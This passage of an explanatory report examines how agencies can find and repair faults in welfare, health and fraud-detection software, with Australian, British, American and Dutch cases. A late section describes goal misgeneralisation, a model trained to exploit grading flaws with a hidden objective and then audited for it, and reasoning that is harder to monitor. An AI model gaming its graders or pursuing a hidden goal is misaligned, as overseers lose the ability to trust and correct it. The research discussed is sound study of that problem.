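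The agency has little financial reason to hurry, since it keeps the £100,000 a month that the claimants lose. In South Africa, an applicant whom SASSA wrongly refused every month after the High Court's judgment had lost about R7,000 by the appeal hearing 19 months later. Money could not have given Kronblad's son back his school years.

### How to tell whether an instrument works

Reviews should be measured first by how many errors they find and how many the agency then corrects. An ordinary appeal can correct one decision, while a court ruling or audit may lead an agency to correct thousands. Agencies can also correct far fewer errors than a review finds. Gothenburg's auditors identified a fault that had put hundreds of children in the wrong schools, but about 700 stayed there.

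Reviewers may find few errors because there are few, because they are lenient, as they were at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, or because they cannot see the evidence. South Africa could find out which explanation is right by having an independent panel re-examine a random 1,000 appeals and let the applicants explain their bank deposits. At the success rate Brickhill gave, the tribunal would have allowed about 10 of them. If the panel found that another 200 should have succeeded, the tribunal would be catching about 5% of the errors that reach it. If the panel found only two or three more, the 99% refusal rate would be much less alarming than he suggested.

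The other measure is the time from the first complaint about a fault to a change in the system. To calculate it, an agency would have to record what each complaint is about and link it to any later change in the software. In the Dutch city, campaigners could not tell what Avola's error reports contained or what anyone did in response. An agency that kept such records could publish the typical delay each year and how many complaints about the same fault it received before acting.

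## Correcting coded rules when nobody can say what they were for

After an agency accepts a complaint about its software, it still has to change the program. If the program is old and its builders have left, nobody may be able to explain why it treats a claimant as it does. Three things may be missing, and the agency would look for each in a different place.

| What is missing | What nobody can say | Where to look |
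|---|---|---|
| The legal purpose | What lawmakers wanted to achieve | Statutes, parliamentary records, court rulings |
| The specification | What the program should do | Business rules, contracts, old test cases |
| The builders' working knowledge | What else will change if someone alters a line | The builders, or experiments on the code |

An agency can lose one of these and keep the others. Technical experts can no longer separate the decision rules of the Dutch child benefit system from the rest of its code, although anyone can still look up the law on child benefit. Citron could describe exactly what the incorrect Medicaid rules in Colorado's system did, but no law authorised them.

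### Knowledge that programmers cannot write down

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought the builders' working knowledge was the hardest to replace. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers mainly produce an understanding of how a program relates to the world it deals with, and that code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory. A programmer who has it can explain why each part of the program is as it is. She can also fit a new demand into the existing design, because she sees how it resembles something the program already does. Naur thought no written rules could capture this sense of resemblance.

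One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A new team that wanted to extend it received the full documentation, the annotated code and advice from the original team. Several of the new team's proposals still made no use of features that the documents discussed at length, and would have ruined a simple design. The original programmers saw this at once and suggested easier changes. Later programmers worked without their help, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless.

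Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if computers go on running it. He thought a new team could not rebuild that understanding from documents alone, and should usually discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

He bases this strong claim on only two cases from his own experience, the compiler and a system for monitoring factories. The compiler team also had the demanding goal of extending a program without spoiling its design, whereas a benefits agency can tolerate badly designed code as long as payments are correct.

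A French project is a better test. The French tax authority calculates income tax with a program in its own language, M, which dates from 1990. The authority had lost some of the expertise needed to maintain the system, and its staff were handling new tax laws with workarounds in another language. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021), Denis Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko describe how they worked out what programs in M do. They wrote a new compiler, replaced the workarounds, and checked the results against the authority's private test cases. The authority then began moving its system to the new compiler.

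Outsiders can therefore work out what an old program does, well enough to run it. But these outsiders had the code, the tests and the authority's cooperation, and they still did not recover the reasons for the program's behaviour. If the old program gives someone the wrong allowance, a perfect translation will do the same. Naur seems right that reasons are hard to recover, but too pessimistic about how much a new team can do without them.

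### Penalties for missed appointments

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a harder case because its software can take away someone's income. Since July 2018, the framework has penalised people on unemployment payments who miss "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs or meeting an employment adviser.

A jobseeker who misses an appointment without a valid reason normally receives a demerit. After three demerits, her employment services provider interviews her about whether she can manage her obligations. After five within six months, Services Australia, which pays benefits, makes its own assessment. If it finds her capable, she enters the "Penalty Zone". Her first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs her a week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third cancels her payment, so she has to wait four weeks and apply again. Outside exceptional cases, the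 payment is at most A$836.50 a fortnight, while researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and runs the software. In December 2024 it hired the consultancy Deloitte to find out whether the software was operating as intended. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) reports that the system had no comprehensive design register to record how its parts work, and no traceability map to link each coded rule to the law or policy that justifies it. Without such a map, staff cannot easily tell which code to change when Parliament amends an Act. The business rules made this harder by mixing conditions for penalties with instructions that only kept the software running.

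The designers had built a rules engine, a component that keeps the rules in one place so that staff can change them. But programmers often bypassed it and wrote fixes directly into the program, which left thousands of lines of code that duplicated or contradicted each other. Deloitte partly blames the lack of a maintenance budget. Naur's compiler had declined in much the same way.

The department had acknowledged three incidents in which the software harmed people.

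| Found | What went wrong | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Two errors kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long | 1,165 |
| February 2024 | The repair of those errors kept some people in the Penalty Zone after officials had removed a demerit | 73 |
| May 2024 | People entered the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing them | 88 |
| Total | | 1,326 |

The department called all three "IT defects", but Deloitte disagreed about the first and last. In those incidents the code ran as designed in 2018, but the designers had translated the law and policy badly. This made Deloitte more confident that the software was stable, but less confident in the decisions it made.

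Deloitte also repeats the department's account that the earliest errors went undetected until July 2023. The timeline in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) shows that the department's IT staff had identified one of them in April 2020. Missing documents cannot explain why the department took more than three years to correct an error its IT staff knew about.

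### From "must" to "may"

The most serious failure began with a one-word change to section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. Until April 2022, an official who found that a jobseeker had persistently failed to meet her obligations, with no reasonable excuse for the latest failure, had to reduce or cancel her payment. The change from "must" to "may" meant that officials now had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, even for someone with no excuse. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

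Nobody changed the software, so when an official recorded that a jobseeker had no reasonable excuse for a third failure, the program still cancelled her payment immediately, as it had since 2018. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that 964 people lost their payments unlawfully in this way between April 2022 and July 2024. Some reports give the figure as 9,642 because they misread a footnote mark as an extra digit. Some of the 964 might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances, but nobody knows how many.

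The people who drafted the amendments were still there, but they had misunderstood each other. DEWR's policy team wanted to support existing practice and assumed the lawyers knew how much of it was automatic, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording would require. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were therefore "never designed to support automation of decisions". Services Australia noticed the removal of "must" in April 2021 and told DEWR that it was "critically important" to discuss it. DEWR replied that the bill was not supposed to change any processes, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

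Deloitte leaves these cancellations out of its error rate. It divides the 1,326 people in the acknowledged incidents by more than 640,000 cases a month over five years, and gets less than 0.01%. It compares this with error rates of 5% to 6.5% for manual data processing, and concludes that the errors do not justify suspending the whole framework. But many of the monthly cases involve no penalty, so they reveal little about how often penalties are wrong. The manual figure comes partly from research into spreadsheet mistakes, which are a poor guide to errors in legal decisions. The error rate for cancellations under section 42AF(2) was 100%, because nobody made the decision the law required.

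The known totals may also be too low. When DEWR paused two more kinds of penalty in March 2025, the welfare body ACOSS said the failures behind them affected more than 10,000 people.

### Tests that the program could pass

DEWR tested its software before each release by comparing the code with the business rules. If the rule was "cancel after a third failure with no excuse" and the software did that, the software passed. The Ombudsman could not establish that any of these tests compared the software with the Act. DEWR also reviewed demerits and trained the people making decisions, but neither could reveal a missing step in the software.

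Services Australia checked whether officials' decisions had support in legislation and policy. The Commonwealth Ombudsman said its checkers were unlikely to notice the fault because the agency assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. Its agreement with DEWR required only "case studies" on penalties, and only when DEWR asked for them.

DEWR learned of the fault in September 2023, 17 months after the law changed, when outside lawyers mentioned it while advising on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman thought that once DEWR had the draft, it should have acted well before July, and that by waiting it had passed the risk to jobseekers.

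Even pausing cancellations did not always stop them. In September 2024 DEWR found a fault in a different kind of cancellation, for people who fail to get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. The program was counting from the wrong notice, so people had two days less to respond. DEWR paused these cancellations on 24 September, but another 45 people lost their payments afterwards because of errors in its internal processes.

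### References that led nowhere

Deloitte's review contained errors of its own. In August 2025 a journalist told DEWR that an academic had found serious mistakes in the full report's references. For example, the report cited two nonexistent books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and gave the wrong title for an article by another academic, Terry Carney.

Deloitte told the finance department that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, according to letters in *Urgent response requested* (Rishniw, 2025), which DEWR released under freedom of information law. Deloitte said these tools had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had approved AI only for analysing the code, and it complained that Deloitte had not told it about this likely cause. It asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte corrected the references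 and a faulty summary of Deanna Amato's case against Robodebt, and said that its findings had not changed. The publication page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026.

The review's central findings are probably sound, since they rest on interviews, internal documents and analysis of the code, and the Ombudsman's own investigation found some of the same problems. But Deloitte also could not check live data and saw only part of the older code. It did not examine Services Australia's systems or the decisions that people made, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025).

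These footnotes looked complete until somebody tried to follow them. A traceability map links a coded rule to a law much as a footnote links a claim to its source, so an agency that asks a language model to fill in the legal basis for each rule could get a map with the same defect. Someone has to check the map by reading each section of the Act it cites.

### Repairing one rule

The cancellation rule shows how an agency could repair a system like this. The agency should first stop the harmful action and leave the rest running, because switching off a whole benefits system might leave people without payments. A written decision to pause is not enough, as those 45 people found. Deloitte recommended blocking paused cancellations from passing between DEWR's system and Services Australia's. A block at that point works even if nobody understands the code behind it, and staff can check daily that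 there have been no cancellations.

The agency should also make only unavoidable changes to the code and keep a copy of the last working version. In the meantime, some people will keep payments that the agency could lawfully have stopped, but this is usually a smaller harm than leaving others with no income.

Next, the agency records what the program does by running invented cases through it, a method programmers call characterisation testing. The cases should come in pairs that differ in one respect. Suppose Dan and Joe have both missed a third appointment with no reasonable excuse, but Dan turned up the same afternoon. If the program cancels both payments, and does the same for every similar pair, it does not take such circumstances into account. A language model can suggest what a passage of code does, and Deloitte used one for part of its technical work, but only a test can confirm the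 suggestion.

The agency then compares the results with the law:

| Third failure | Law before April 2022 | Law since April 2022 | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable excuse | Keep payment | Keep payment | Keeps payment |
| No excuse, cancelling is appropriate | Cancel | An official may cancel | Cancels |
| No excuse, cancelling is not appropriate | Cancel | An official may keep the payment | Cancels |

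On this point the program matched the law until April 2022, then became unlawful without any change to its code. A test that only compared each release with the previous one would have missed this. Even when cancelling is appropriate, the program can no longer lawfully decide to cancel, because an official has to make that decision.

Repeating this for every rule produces the missing traceability map. A few entries might look like this (the last two are invented):

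| Coded rule | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel after a third failure with no excuse | Section 42AF(2) | Leaves out the official's decision |
| Cancel 28 days after notice of the failure | Section 42AM | Counts from the wrong notice |
| Copy the jobseeker's status to a second database each night | None needed | Technical, so keep it |
| Ignore appointments missed by less than 15 minutes | None found | Someone must decide |

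The 15-minute allowance may come from an old policy that nobody filed, or a programmer may have added it because buses in one town ran late. If a rule with no known legal basis harms people, the agency should stop applying it while it looks for a legal basis. If the rule helps people, removing it immediately could cause new harm, so someone with the authority to set policy should first decide whether to keep it.

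When the new version is ready, the agency runs both versions on the same past cases, without letting either affect a payment. Suppose the results differ in 300 of 10,000 cases, and the corrections on the map explain 280. The agency then has to investigate the other 20. It might find that 12 come from mistakes in the new version and 8 from a lawful exemption for bereaved people that was in the old code but missing from the map. Cases on which the versions agree may still be wrong, because both could contain the same error.

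For the 964 cancellations, the new version should send every case to an official and cancel no payments itself. The official would need enough information and time to consider the person's circumstances, and an option other than "cancel", since without one "may" would in practice become "must" again.

Such a comparison might have prevented the February 2024 incident if the past cases had included people whose demerits officials had removed. Deloitte attributes the incident to the tangled code and to how well DEWR had followed its own testing procedures.

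The agency must also choose between patching the old program and rebuilding it. A patch makes sense when the fault is confined to one place and the tests cover everything around it. If repairs keep causing new faults, Naur's advice to start again becomes more attractive. But discarding the old code all at once would also discard unrecorded rules such as the exemption for bereaved people. It is usually safer to rebuild one rule at a time and keep the old version for comparison until the new one replaces it.

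### The penalties that came back

By August 2025 DEWR was testing and mapping every process that could affect a payment. A year later its new head set out a timetable. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026) wrote that paused penalties would return only when he was satisfied that the software and the decision-making would follow the law.

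According to DEWR, cancellations resumed on 26 October 2026 for people who do not get back in touch within four weeks, as did suspensions for people who refuse work. The department expects the remaining penalties, including those under section 42AF(2), to return in early 2027, once it has built human decisions into the process. That would be more than two and a half years after it first paused them. Shepparton News reports that Duggan said the timetable was long because these penalties are more complex to make lawful.

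DEWR may have been able to restore the four-week rule sooner partly because a program can count days correctly but cannot exercise an official's discretion. But the rule affects many more people. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, says more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the resumed rules in one year before the pause. If that is right, a fault in 1% of these cancellations would affect about 800 people a year, nearly as many as lost their payments unlawfully under section 42AF(2) in more than two years.

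The same campaign group objects in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) that the resumed cancellations happen without human oversight. Other welfare groups warned of unresolved legal concerns, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). DEWR had made the restart conditional on successful testing. DEWR could answer some of these critics by publishing the test results and the part of its map that covers the two resumed rules.

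### Writing the code beneath the law

A traceability map is only useful if staff update it whenever the law or the code changes. Merigoux, who worked on the French tax compiler, also helped create Catala, a programming language that makes this easier. *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes how a programmer copies the text of a statute into a file and writes the code for each passage beneath it. Lawyers and programmers can then check the code against the statute together.

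Catala also follows the structure of statutes, which often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in others. Programmers using most other languages tend to merge these into one long set of conditions, which is hard to match with the statute afterwards. In Catala, the code for each exception can sit beneath the statutory text it implements, so when lawmakers amend a section, programmers can go straight to the code that may need to change.

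The researchers tested the Catala language on part of American income tax law and on French family benefits, and found an error in the official implementation of the benefits. This suggests that Catala could also help repair old systems. A team can write a second program directly from the law, without knowing what the original builders intended, and compare its results with the old program's. Any difference points to a mistake in one of the programs or to an ambiguous passage of law.

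If DEWR had kept its rules like this, whoever changed "must" to "may" would have seen the cancellation code immediately below. The policy team and the lawyers would then have found it harder to keep their different assumptions, though nobody would have been forced to correct the code.

Catala works best for laws that set out a calculation. If a law says an official "may" cancel a payment, Catala code cannot determine when she should do so, and at best it can stop for her to decide. A faithful translation also reproduces the faults of the law. A Catala version of regulation 54 of the universal credit rules would have counted Maya's two wages in the same month, just as the existing program did.

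### Whether the statute is enough

People can often correct a program that makes public decisions without first finding out what its builders intended. An Act of Parliament remains in force after the programmers leave, and it binds the agency whatever the programmers had in mind. The lawyers found the fault in the cancellation rule without Naur's "theory" of the software. They needed to know only that the law gave officials a choice and that officials were not making it.

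DEWR's policy team had wanted the amendment to leave existing practice unchanged, but that intention did not make any of the cancellations lawful. Because the law sets the standard, a public agency can check a coded rule against it even when nobody remembers what the rule was for. A shop that has forgotten why its software offers some customers a discount has no outside text to settle who should get one. An agency whose model learned its goal from past decisions may also be unable to make this check, because the model may contain no written rule to compare with the law.

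But a statute may settle only part of the question. The word "may" makes it unlawful to cancel every payment automatically, but leaves open which payments an official should cancel. The explanatory memorandum refers to penalties that would have "no practical effect" or would not be "the appropriate response". One official might read this as sparing only people who quickly make up for a missed appointment, while another might also spare someone who would lose her home. Both readings seem possible, and they would lead to different screens, training and results.

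DEWR will have to choose among such readings before it can finish the repair. Guidance with examples would make decisions more consistent, but telling officials always to cancel after a third failure would recreate the old rule and risk unlawfully fettering their discretion. DEWR should publish the guidance and record who approved it and why, so that a later team does not have to guess.

Laws also go out of date, and repairing the code cannot fix that. Deloitte criticised the framework for assuming that people will not comply and for applying the same escalating penalties regardless of their circumstances. Some of this comes from the software, but a lawful version could still cancel the payment of someone already below the poverty line. Parliament should decide whether that should happen, and programmers should not settle it by quietly coding a gentler rule.

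Parliament can also leave an agency to write part of the standard. In 2022, Parliament required the head of DEWR to establish a Digital Protections Framework, covering matters such as natural justice, privacy and freedom from bias in digital employment services. DEWR drafted one in 2022 and 2023, then postponed it to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions. It consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when the first cancellations resumed.

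## Correcting a system that learned its goal from data

The lawyers who found the fault in Australia's cancellation rule could compare a line of code with a section of an Act. Nobody writes such a line for a system that learns from data. Its developers collect past cases, choose one recorded outcome as the target, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches the target as closely as possible. The finished program might multiply a claimant's number of past addresses by 0.37. That number has no basis in any Act, and the developers can only say that it fitted the past cases best.

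The developers did choose the target, though, and an agency can ask whether they chose well. Agencies usually care about something that hasn't been recorded, such as need or dishonesty, so developers train the program to predict a recorded proxy instead. A program can predict the proxy very well and still pick the wrong people.

### Patients ranked by cost

Suppose a health programme can give two of five patients regular help from a nurse. The help is meant for the sickest, but the programme's developers have better records of spending than of illness.

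| Patient | Cost of care last year | Uncontrolled illnesses now | Rank by cost | Rank by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $12,000 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | $9,000 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Carol | $7,000 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| David | $4,000 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Ellen | $1,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Carol and David are the sickest patients, but a program that ranks patients by cost selects Ann and Ben. Carol's care costs less than Ann's, perhaps because Carol cannot get time off work to see a doctor. Even if the program predicted every bill to the dollar, it would still leave out Carol and David, so collecting more data on bills would not help them.

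With four places, both rankings would choose the same people, so the choice of target matters more when places are scarce. Moon and Guha (2026) prove a related result in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Under strict rankings, the ratio between two groups' chances of getting help can grow without limit as places run out.

American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used program and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The program predicted costs, and because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Black patients made up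 17.7% of those who received extra help. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%.

According to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, the software covered 70 million patients a year and predicted their costs accurately. An auditor who checked only its accuracy would probably have passed it.

One of the researchers, Sendhil Mullainathan, argues that software is easier to fix than people, and this case supports him. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost. The bias, measured by how many more chronic illnesses Black patients had than white patients with the same score, fell by 84%. The test used the company's data, so it does not show what hospitals did afterwards. In October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators asked the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, either to show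 that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it.

Illness is also harder to measure than the table suggests. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower bills, so a program that predicts diagnoses will still miss some of the people it is most important to find. Cost would have been the right target for an insurer that only wanted to forecast its spending.

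### A liver score that stops at five years

Cost was an obviously imperfect measure of illness. The target of Britain's system for allocating donor livers sounds much closer to ideal. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the system introduced in 2018 should increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

When a liver becomes available, a program estimates how long each adult on the UK waiting list would live with it and without it. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The program counts only the first five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose five years because they lacked readily available data for a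 longer period.

Suppose two patients would die within five years without a transplant. The lifetimes after a transplant are invented, but the other figures are typical of the program's predictions for patients around these ages.

| | Patient aged 35 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected life without a transplant | 2.4 years | 0.7 years |
| Expected life with a transplant | 30 years | 12 years |
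| Lifetime gain | 27.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life with a transplant, first five years only | 4.3 years | 4.4 years |
| Gain that the score counts | 1.9 years | 3.7 years |

The older patient's score is almost twice as high, although the younger patient would gain more than twice as many years. At the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh, the median modelled score was 706 days for patients aged 25 to 49 and 1,317 days for those aged 60 or over, although the two groups were equally ill on the standard scales. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant.

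A patient group had warned in 2015, before the scheme began, that a five-year limit would underestimate how much younger patients gain.

The limit also changed what the score measures. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so the program predicts roughly four and a half years for most groups. As Narayanan and colleagues explain, the score therefore depends mostly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals the health service considered: helping the sickest first, getting the most life from each liver, and giving each liver to whoever would gain the most extra life. The service chose the third goal, but the program mostly ranks the sickest patients first.

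This result can reasonably be defended, because the 65-year-old in the table will probably die within a year without a transplant, whereas the 35-year-old may live long enough to receive a later liver. If she does, giving this one to the older patient saves both. After the scheme began, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and death rates evened out between age groups. According to the website agediscrimination.info, younger patients also waited longer under earlier arrangements. The defence is weaker if new older patients keep joining the list and overtaking the younger one until she becomes dangerously ill, because the score does not count the decades she stands to lose.

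One doctor overstated the problem by telling the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. The score covers only some transplants. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, for instance, go to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

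NHS Blood and Transplant has corrected other faults. The original program predicted that patients with cancer would live longer than otherwise identical patients without it, so it rarely offered them livers in its first three years. The organisation updated the estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped taking into account whether a patient was in hospital. Neither change removed the five-year limit. The organisation then began a wider review of the scheme's goals, with a final report due by summer 2025.

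### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam's welfare office wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of the cases it did investigate. Its investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and they find no wrongdoing in more than half of their investigations of applicants. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which applications investigators should examine.

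The city took great care to make the model fair and gave its code to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 facts about each applicant, but not gender or ethnic background. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects a score. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

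The model was trained to predict whether officials had considered a case "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. It therefore learned what officials would find suspicious, along with any prejudices they had. Staff could not determine whether those past judgements were right by looking at how each fact affected a score.

The city tested the model for bias, but the result depended on how it measured bias. These are the figures for the original model, per 1,000 applicants in each group:

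| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 26% | 44% |

The model flagged blameless non-Dutch applicants at a higher rate than blameless Dutch ones, even though a larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. This was possible because officials had labelled a larger share of the non-Dutch cases as worth investigating, about 60% against 47% on these figures. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged (the second row), because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

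Suppose the city could remove 40 wrongful flags from the non-Dutch group without losing any correct ones. Both groups would then have 137 wrongful flags, but these would make up 28% of all non-Dutch flags and 40% of all Dutch flags, so the gap between those shares would nearly double. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, but the city did not have such a model.

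It tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. Suspicious cases counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one, and unsuspicious cases were weighted the opposite way. This correction is sensible if officials had been too suspicious of foreigners, but it teaches the model something false if the groups actually made errors at different rates. The labels could not show which was true, because they came from the same officials whose judgment was in question.

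After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In internal tests it was also 20% better than caseworkers at finding cases worth investigating. The city then tested it on nearly 1,600 live applications over a few months in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding cases worth investigating. Its bias had also reversed, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

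More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A threshold that suits the training cases will probably be too low in normal use, which would explain the high number of flags. The city could have raised the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men (an invented figure). The 22% difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men. A model equally likely to wrongly flag men and women would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in 13. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year of testing, which might have settled the question but would have exposed more real applicants to the model's errors.

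The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €535,000. It went back to using caseworkers, whom it had found in its own analysis to be more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It then repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, which the city last changed in September 2025, lists the tool as out of use but still includes the claim that the model can assess applications better than staff can.

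Some critics thought the city had chosen the wrong problem. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues for addressing the deeper causes of discrimination instead of adjusting a model afterwards. The city's bias tests could not have revealed either concern, because they were all based on the premise that the city should search for suspicious applicants.

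### When the target is right but the system learns something else

In the health and liver cases, the developers chose a poor target, and the programs did what they were trained to do. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good target. This failure, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation, happens when the intended goal and another goal always coincide in training, so that pursuing either one earns the highest score. It appears only in new conditions, when the two goals no longer coincide and the system competently pursues the wrong one.

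Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with a simple video game. They trained a program by rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

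Software that acts on its own could cause an agency the same trouble. Suppose the agency trains a language model to resolve problems with payments, and rewards it only when an official confirms that the claimant has been paid correctly. In every training case, the last step was a letter asking the claimant for a document. The model might learn to send letters rather than to get claimants paid correctly. If the agency then used it for homeless claimants, it would send letters to addresses where they no longer live.

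The two failures need different repairs. An agency with a poor target has to predict something else, as the health researchers did. More data of the same kind will not help. An agency whose system has misgeneralised can keep its target but needs training cases in which the two goals lead to different decisions, such as claimants who can only be reached by phone.

Amsterdam's Smart Check model is a doubtful example of misgeneralisation, even though its bias changed in new conditions. A system that misgeneralises is still good at something, but Smart Check got worse at choosing cases. An ill-fitting threshold, a different mix of applicants and chance are all simpler explanations for the change.

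### Testing what a system has learned

Paired test cases that differ in one respect work on learned systems as well as on old code. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver, did something similar. Health officials had repeatedly told her that she would not understand the score. She found a web application that calculates it, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and discovered how heavily her age counted against her.

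Such tests can reveal faults that are hard to see in the program itself. The liver program used separate formulas for patients with and without cancer, and each looked reasonable alone. The mistake appeared only when researchers ran the same invented patients through both.

Outsiders can also test a system without seeing anyone's personal records. Privacy law barred Amsterdam from sharing its applicants' data, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the journalists knew of no earlier arrangement like this. They had to trust the city's figures, but they found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not checked.

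Like planting errors to test reviewers, behavioural testing covers only the problems somebody has thought of. Testing the letter-writing model on thousands of housed claimants will not show how it treats homeless ones. Researchers therefore also try to examine what a system represents internally. Staff can read the effect of each fact directly from a model like Amsterdam's. A large language model has billions of internal numbers, so researchers use other programs to find patterns of activity that match recognisable ideas, such as flattery or a particular disease. Finding a pattern shows that the model represents an idea, but researchers need further experiments to learn whether the pattern affects the model's decisions.

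*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tested whether such methods work. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the programs that grade such models' answers. One supposed flaw was that the programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing that this was its goal. The three teams that found the goal had access to the model's internal numbers and its training data, while the team that failed could only put questions to the model.

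This is encouraging, but a public agency would have a harder job. The teams knew there was something to find, and the researchers could tell them whether they were right. An agency would have neither advantage. If it buys its software from a contractor, it may also lack the training data and the model itself, as the team that failed did, unless its contract gives auditors access to both.

Laboratories are also trying to automate the repair of such faults. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of automated researchers, AI systems that worked on repairing alignment failures. An alignment failure occurs when a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. An agency that used such tools would still have to specify what it wanted its system to do. This was the hard part in Amsterdam, where the city, its advisers and welfare recipients disagreed about whether to build the model at all.

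Reviewers can also look for signs of a wrong goal in the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, but this method may be getting less useful. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor. An agency should therefore be wary of treating a model's written reasoning as a record of why it decided a case.

The experiments with the video game, the planted goal and the automated repairs were all done in laboratories. No public agency has shown that it can use these methods to find an unknown goal in a system that decides people's benefits or care. Evidence from real public systems supports simpler tests, such as changing a patient's age or counting wrongful flags by group.

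Even simple tests depend on good records. When Amsterdam reran its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its results differed from those it had published. An agency should keep the exact data it used, the instructions it gave the people who labelled the cases, and a note of who chose the target and why. The liver score's developers recorded why they stopped at five years, so a reviewer with records covering more years can check whether the reason still holds.

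## Stopping a system and repairing past decisions

While an agency investigates its software, the software usually goes on deciding cases. To stop it, the agency needs an official with authority to order the stop, a technical block that works, a safe default for people whose cases are undecided, and staff who can decide those cases by hand.

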